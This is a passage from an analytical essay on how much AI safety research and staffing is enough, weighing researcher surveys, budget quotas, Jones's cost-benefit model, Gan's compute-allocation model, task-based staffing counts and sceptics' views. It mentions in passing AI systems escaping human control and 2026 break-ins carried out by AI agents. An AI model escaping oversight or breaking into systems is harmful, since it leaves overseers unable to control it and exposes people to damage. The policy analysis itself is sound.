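These results show whether researchers want safety to get more priority, but not how much more. The 2021 survey asked how much researchers should prioritise safety "relative to today", on a scale from "much less" to "much more". Someone who wants safety's share to rise from 2% to 3% could give the same answer as someone who wants it to reach a third. The question left out what else would have to shrink. It also described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few researchers would object to that.

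The amount of safety work that "today" refers to also changes. Safety's share of papers at three leading conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, so some of the 72% may already have the increase they wanted.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest edition of its survey answered, down from 15% in 2023. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how much a low response rate could skew the results. If researchers who worry about risk were three times as likely to answer as others, a view held by 40% of respondents would be held by only about 20% of researchers. The same correction would lower support for more safety research from 72% to 46%. Supporters would still be a majority if they were less than about 2.6 times as likely to answer as others.

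A bias that large seems unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that the project pays people to take part. In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That is a different question, but the matching answers make it less likely that a few worried people produced the result. The survey probably under-represents staff of frontier developers, because their employers now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from, and that gap is harder to fill.

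More than half of the researchers who want more safety research don't want AI to slow down, since 34% of all researchers in the latest edition preferred slower development over the next five years. Another 34% preferred faster development.

### A fixed share of the budget

The best-known target comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (published in *Science* in 2024). They called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a related rule that would reserve minimum shares of a developer's computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see.

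What a third would require depends on what people count:

| Measure | Present level | Increase needed to reach a third |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 5.6 times |
| Papers on safety or ethics at ten conferences, 2025 | 12.4% | 2.7 times |
| Technical researchers outside China, if 10,000 work on capabilities | 594 people | 8.4 times |

The last row requires 5,000 safety researchers, because a one-in-three share means one safety researcher for every two working on capabilities. If the field could grow 32% a year, the faster of the two invented rates in the discussion of senior researchers and trainees, reaching that number would take almost eight years. A company could move a third of its money or chips to safety much sooner. If funding grows before the number of researchers does, much of it may go to higher salaries for researchers already in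 the field.

A quota is easy to understand and, for computing power, possible to monitor. But its size is a judgement about priorities, and people could defend a quarter or a half on similar grounds. A quota would also strengthen companies' existing incentive to relabel ordinary work as safety. Gan notes that outsiders can tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

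### Weighing the cost against the risk

Economists can instead ask how much people should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from two facts about the US. Policymakers value a life at around $10 million, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the country gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

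If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

The Covid figure gives an answer about one-eighth as large. The same rate of sacrifice would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP to address a 1% risk, or 0.7% a year over two decades. But a country might have been justified in giving up more during the pandemic than it did.

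Jones's model also accounts for how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he considers, it justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. A simplified calculation, not Jones's own, shows why effectiveness matters so much.

Suppose each person faces a probability δ of dying from AI in the next ten years and values survival at V = $10 million. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of the risk, and every h dollars per person halves the removable part that is left. After x dollars, the remaining risk is

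δ(1 − φ + φ · 2^(−x/h)).

It is worth spending another dollar as long as it removes more than a dollar's worth of risk. The best amount is therefore

x = h · log₂(φδV · ln 2 / h),

or nothing if this is negative. The last column below assumes GDP of $90,000 per person.

| Risk over ten years | Removable part | Cost of each halving, per person | Best spending per person | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
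| 1% | 50% | $5,000 | $14,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 50% | $5,000 | $9,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 50% | $5,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 1% | 20% | $5,000 | $7,400 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | $20,000 | $15,900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 50% | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |

As the problem gets harder, the best amount to spend on safety first rises, because each halving of the risk costs more but is still worth buying. Beyond a certain point, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the best amount drops to zero. A high probability of catastrophe therefore justifies large spending only if the money is also expected to reduce the risk by a useful amount.

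Jones's own results also fall when the risk is lower or spending is less effective. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on an investment blog, the recommended spending in his model is about four times US defence spending. This falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending removes only 20% of the risk instead of half. Valuing the lives of future generations raises it to 29.5%.

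Nobody knows the probability that goes into the model. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, while forecasters in a tournament put extinction from AI this century near 3%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about catastrophe before 2050, three mathematicians answered 60–80% and others thought the evidence very weak. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. According to DT Next, he at first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

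The result also depends on how people weigh money against survival. In slides from November 2025, Jones considers a technology that brings rapid growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People would accept up to a 33% chance under logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less. But even people with this more cautious outlook would accept about 25% if the technology also halved the death rate from everything else, because they care little whether they die of cancer or of AI.

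Some people use Jones's result as a budget for AI safety research. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, converts it to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year for the US, and concludes that funding is more than three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) too low. The lower figure is about 510 times the $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025, and 157 times what they expect to give in 2026. The gap with 2025 giving therefore exceeds a factor of 1,000 only in the upper part of the range, and even the top of the range is only about 800 times the giving expected in 2026.

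The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was mostly lost output from people staying at home, not research spending. A country could give up 1% of GDP to reduce AI risk by developing AI more slowly, but it could hardly spend that much on researchers. At $515,000 a person, the amount of 2025 philanthropy per full-time safety worker, $290 billion would pay for about 560,000 people, more than all the AI authors and inventors Zeki counted outside China.

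Gan's model addresses the narrower question of how one developer should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It starts with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the model, danger rises with capability, while safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving its share slows it by about 29%.

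In this scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive over the period, and safety research uses the freed computing, most heavily at the start. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Doing more of the research early helps because knowledge gained in the first months provides protection for the rest of the period. This is an argument against requiring the same share of computing for safety every year.

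Taking the computing for safety work from customers is cheaper than slowing capability research only if a large part of the developer's computing can switch to serving customers once that research ends. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, taking the computing from capability research is cheaper in the model.

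Gan presents the probabilities as part of a scenario, not as estimates. Gan also assumes that how fast researchers learn about safety depends on safety's share of computing, not on the amount, which favours quotas from the outset. In practice, a team whose computing doubles can usually run more experiments even if its share stays the same.

### Standards from other industries

Older industries often tie safety staffing to the size of a task. US airlines, for example, must have roughly one flight attendant for every 50 seats, because the crew has to get everyone out in an emergency. The rule doesn't depend on how many engineers design aircraft. An equivalent rule for AI would set the number of testers per model or investigators per thousand alerts.

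Regulators can also set a limit on risk and leave the company to hire the staff it needs to meet it. A drug company has to give regulators evidence from trials before it can sell a medicine, so the trials determine how many people it needs. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should similarly have to show that their work keeps risk below an acceptable level.

By this standard, present efforts look far too small. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said in a press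 release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

The comparison is loose. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single cyberattack could cause losses that large. The five risks that stayed above 10% include environmental harm and inequality, which no number of alignment researchers could fix. The percentages are also opinions. An aircraft engineer can use data from millions of flights to estimate how often a part fails, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control.

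The analogy also fails because flight attendants follow a procedure that other people have already tested, whereas nobody yet has a procedure for supervising systems more capable than people. Without one, there is no basis for a rule about how many staff it would take. Standards from other industries are therefore more useful for preparedness work than for alignment research.

### Adding up the tasks

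The adequacy test also ties staffing to tasks, which here are the duties that a developer's own framework and the law impose.

The table adds up the staff these duties might require at an imaginary frontier developer that releases four major models a year. All the staffing figures are assumptions.

| Duty | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 4 models × 3 subjects × 1 person-year | 12 |
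| Keep threat models up to date | 3 subjects × 2 people | 6 |
| Write and review safety cases | 4 models × 1.5 person-years | 6 |
| Investigate alerts from monitoring | 100 a day at half an hour each, every day of the year | 10 |
| Respond to incidents | One person on duty at all times | 5 |
| Work with outside auditors and regulators | 3 people | 3 |
| Total | | 42 |

Four such companies would need 168 people, and McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff at four real ones, which suggests a large shortage. The shortage would disappear if each duty took half as many people, because the four would then need 84. It would also disappear if the real companies had twice as many safety staff as McAleese counted, and that count is probably too low. But the shortage could also be larger than these figures suggest, because many of the 90 do research and wouldn't be free for these duties, and the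 table leaves out the engineers who protect models from theft.

A developer could narrow this uncertainty by recording how long its staff spend on each duty. The total would still show only how many people are needed to do the listed work to the present standard. If testing misses the most dangerous behaviour, a company could fill all 42 posts and still be badly prepared.

Research is much harder to treat this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists subjects that researchers from many countries broadly agree deserve study. Checking whether anyone works on each subject would reveal the emptiest areas, but it wouldn't show whether a subject needs five researchers or 500.

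### When would safety stop being neglected?

Some effective altruists have debated online how much safety work would be enough, after hearing informed people suggest that AI safety was no longer neglected or soon wouldn't be. One participant compared it with climate change and national defence. On that view, AI safety would stop being neglected when governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, tens of thousands of people worked on strategy and law, and many of those involved were simply doing a job. The field would also have varied approaches, including backup plans.

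Another participant used the marginal test. The world spends about $1 billion a year on preventing catastrophic pandemics. If AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields once AI safety gets $10 billion a year. The pandemic figure is an old estimate, and the $10 billion target changes whenever spending on pandemics does.

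One person gave 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a clear answer, without endorsing the number. Others wanted to judge by results and consider safety work neglected until promising solutions were on course to arrive in time. That standard measures what people care about, but it confuses effort with success. A field could have far too many people and still fail because its problem is too hard.

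The researcher Carl Shulman was sceptical that public attention would end the neglect of AI safety. He wanted to see whether attention led to more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and whether governments gave safety priority when it conflicted with other goals. In his view, Covid-19 hadn't led the US government to give pandemic prevention that priority, since Congress didn't approve a good prevention plan.

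Shulman also argued that people focused on AI risk attend to whole categories of work that the wider world isn't trying, and that the returns to this work diminish separately from the returns to other work. If he is right, adding 10,000 people to interpretability would barely reduce the value of the first few people in an empty category. The scarcity of conference papers on control somewhat supports his view. A headcount for the whole field can't show whether some categories are still empty.

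The table converts each proposal into a number of people, at $515,000 per person where the proposal gives only a sum of money. McAleese's 2025 count was about 1,100 people.

| Standard | People |
|---|---|
| Task list, four developers, preparedness only | 168 |
| A third of technical researchers, if 10,000 work on capabilities | 5,000 |
| The participant's example | 15,000 |
| Equal marginal value with pandemic prevention ($10 billion a year) | 19,000 |
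| 1% of US GDP ($290 billion a year) | 560,000 |

Every standard except the task list is several times the present total, so the conclusion that safety has too few people holds even if the assumptions change a lot. But most of the standards are based on the premise that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and the conclusion doesn't hold if that premise is rejected.

### If catastrophe is unlikely

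Many researchers reject it, or think other dangers deserve more attention. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He has argued that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter most of the information people receive. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) adds that some sceptics think talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that favour large technology companies over smaller competitors.

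On these premises, the present workforce may already be large enough. The simplified calculation above assumes that half the risk can be removed and that each halving costs $5,000. Under those assumptions, extra spending isn't worth its cost once the ten-year risk falls below about 0.14%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in 10,000 has no reason to want 5,000 people studying it, and might think that 600 is already too many.

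The concern about large companies is also partly justified. The 42 staff in the task list would be less than 1% of Anthropic's employees but most of the staff at a company of 60. If a law imposed the same duties on both, the smaller company might have to close or sell itself to a larger one. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by applying the duties only to the most capable models.

Other sceptics think the staff are working on the wrong problems. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose economic and political effects, which also ranked ahead of misaligned systems. Similarly, 83% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with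 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers suggest that many researchers would divide a larger safety workforce differently from its main funders. They don't show that misalignment is unlikely to matter, since people can worry more about a common harm than about a rare and much worse one.

The break-ins of 2026 weaken the case that enough people already work on preparedness. The agents responsible were nowhere near the superintelligence that LeCun doubts. A sceptic could reasonably want fewer people working on hypothetical future systems and more people checking what today's agents are doing.
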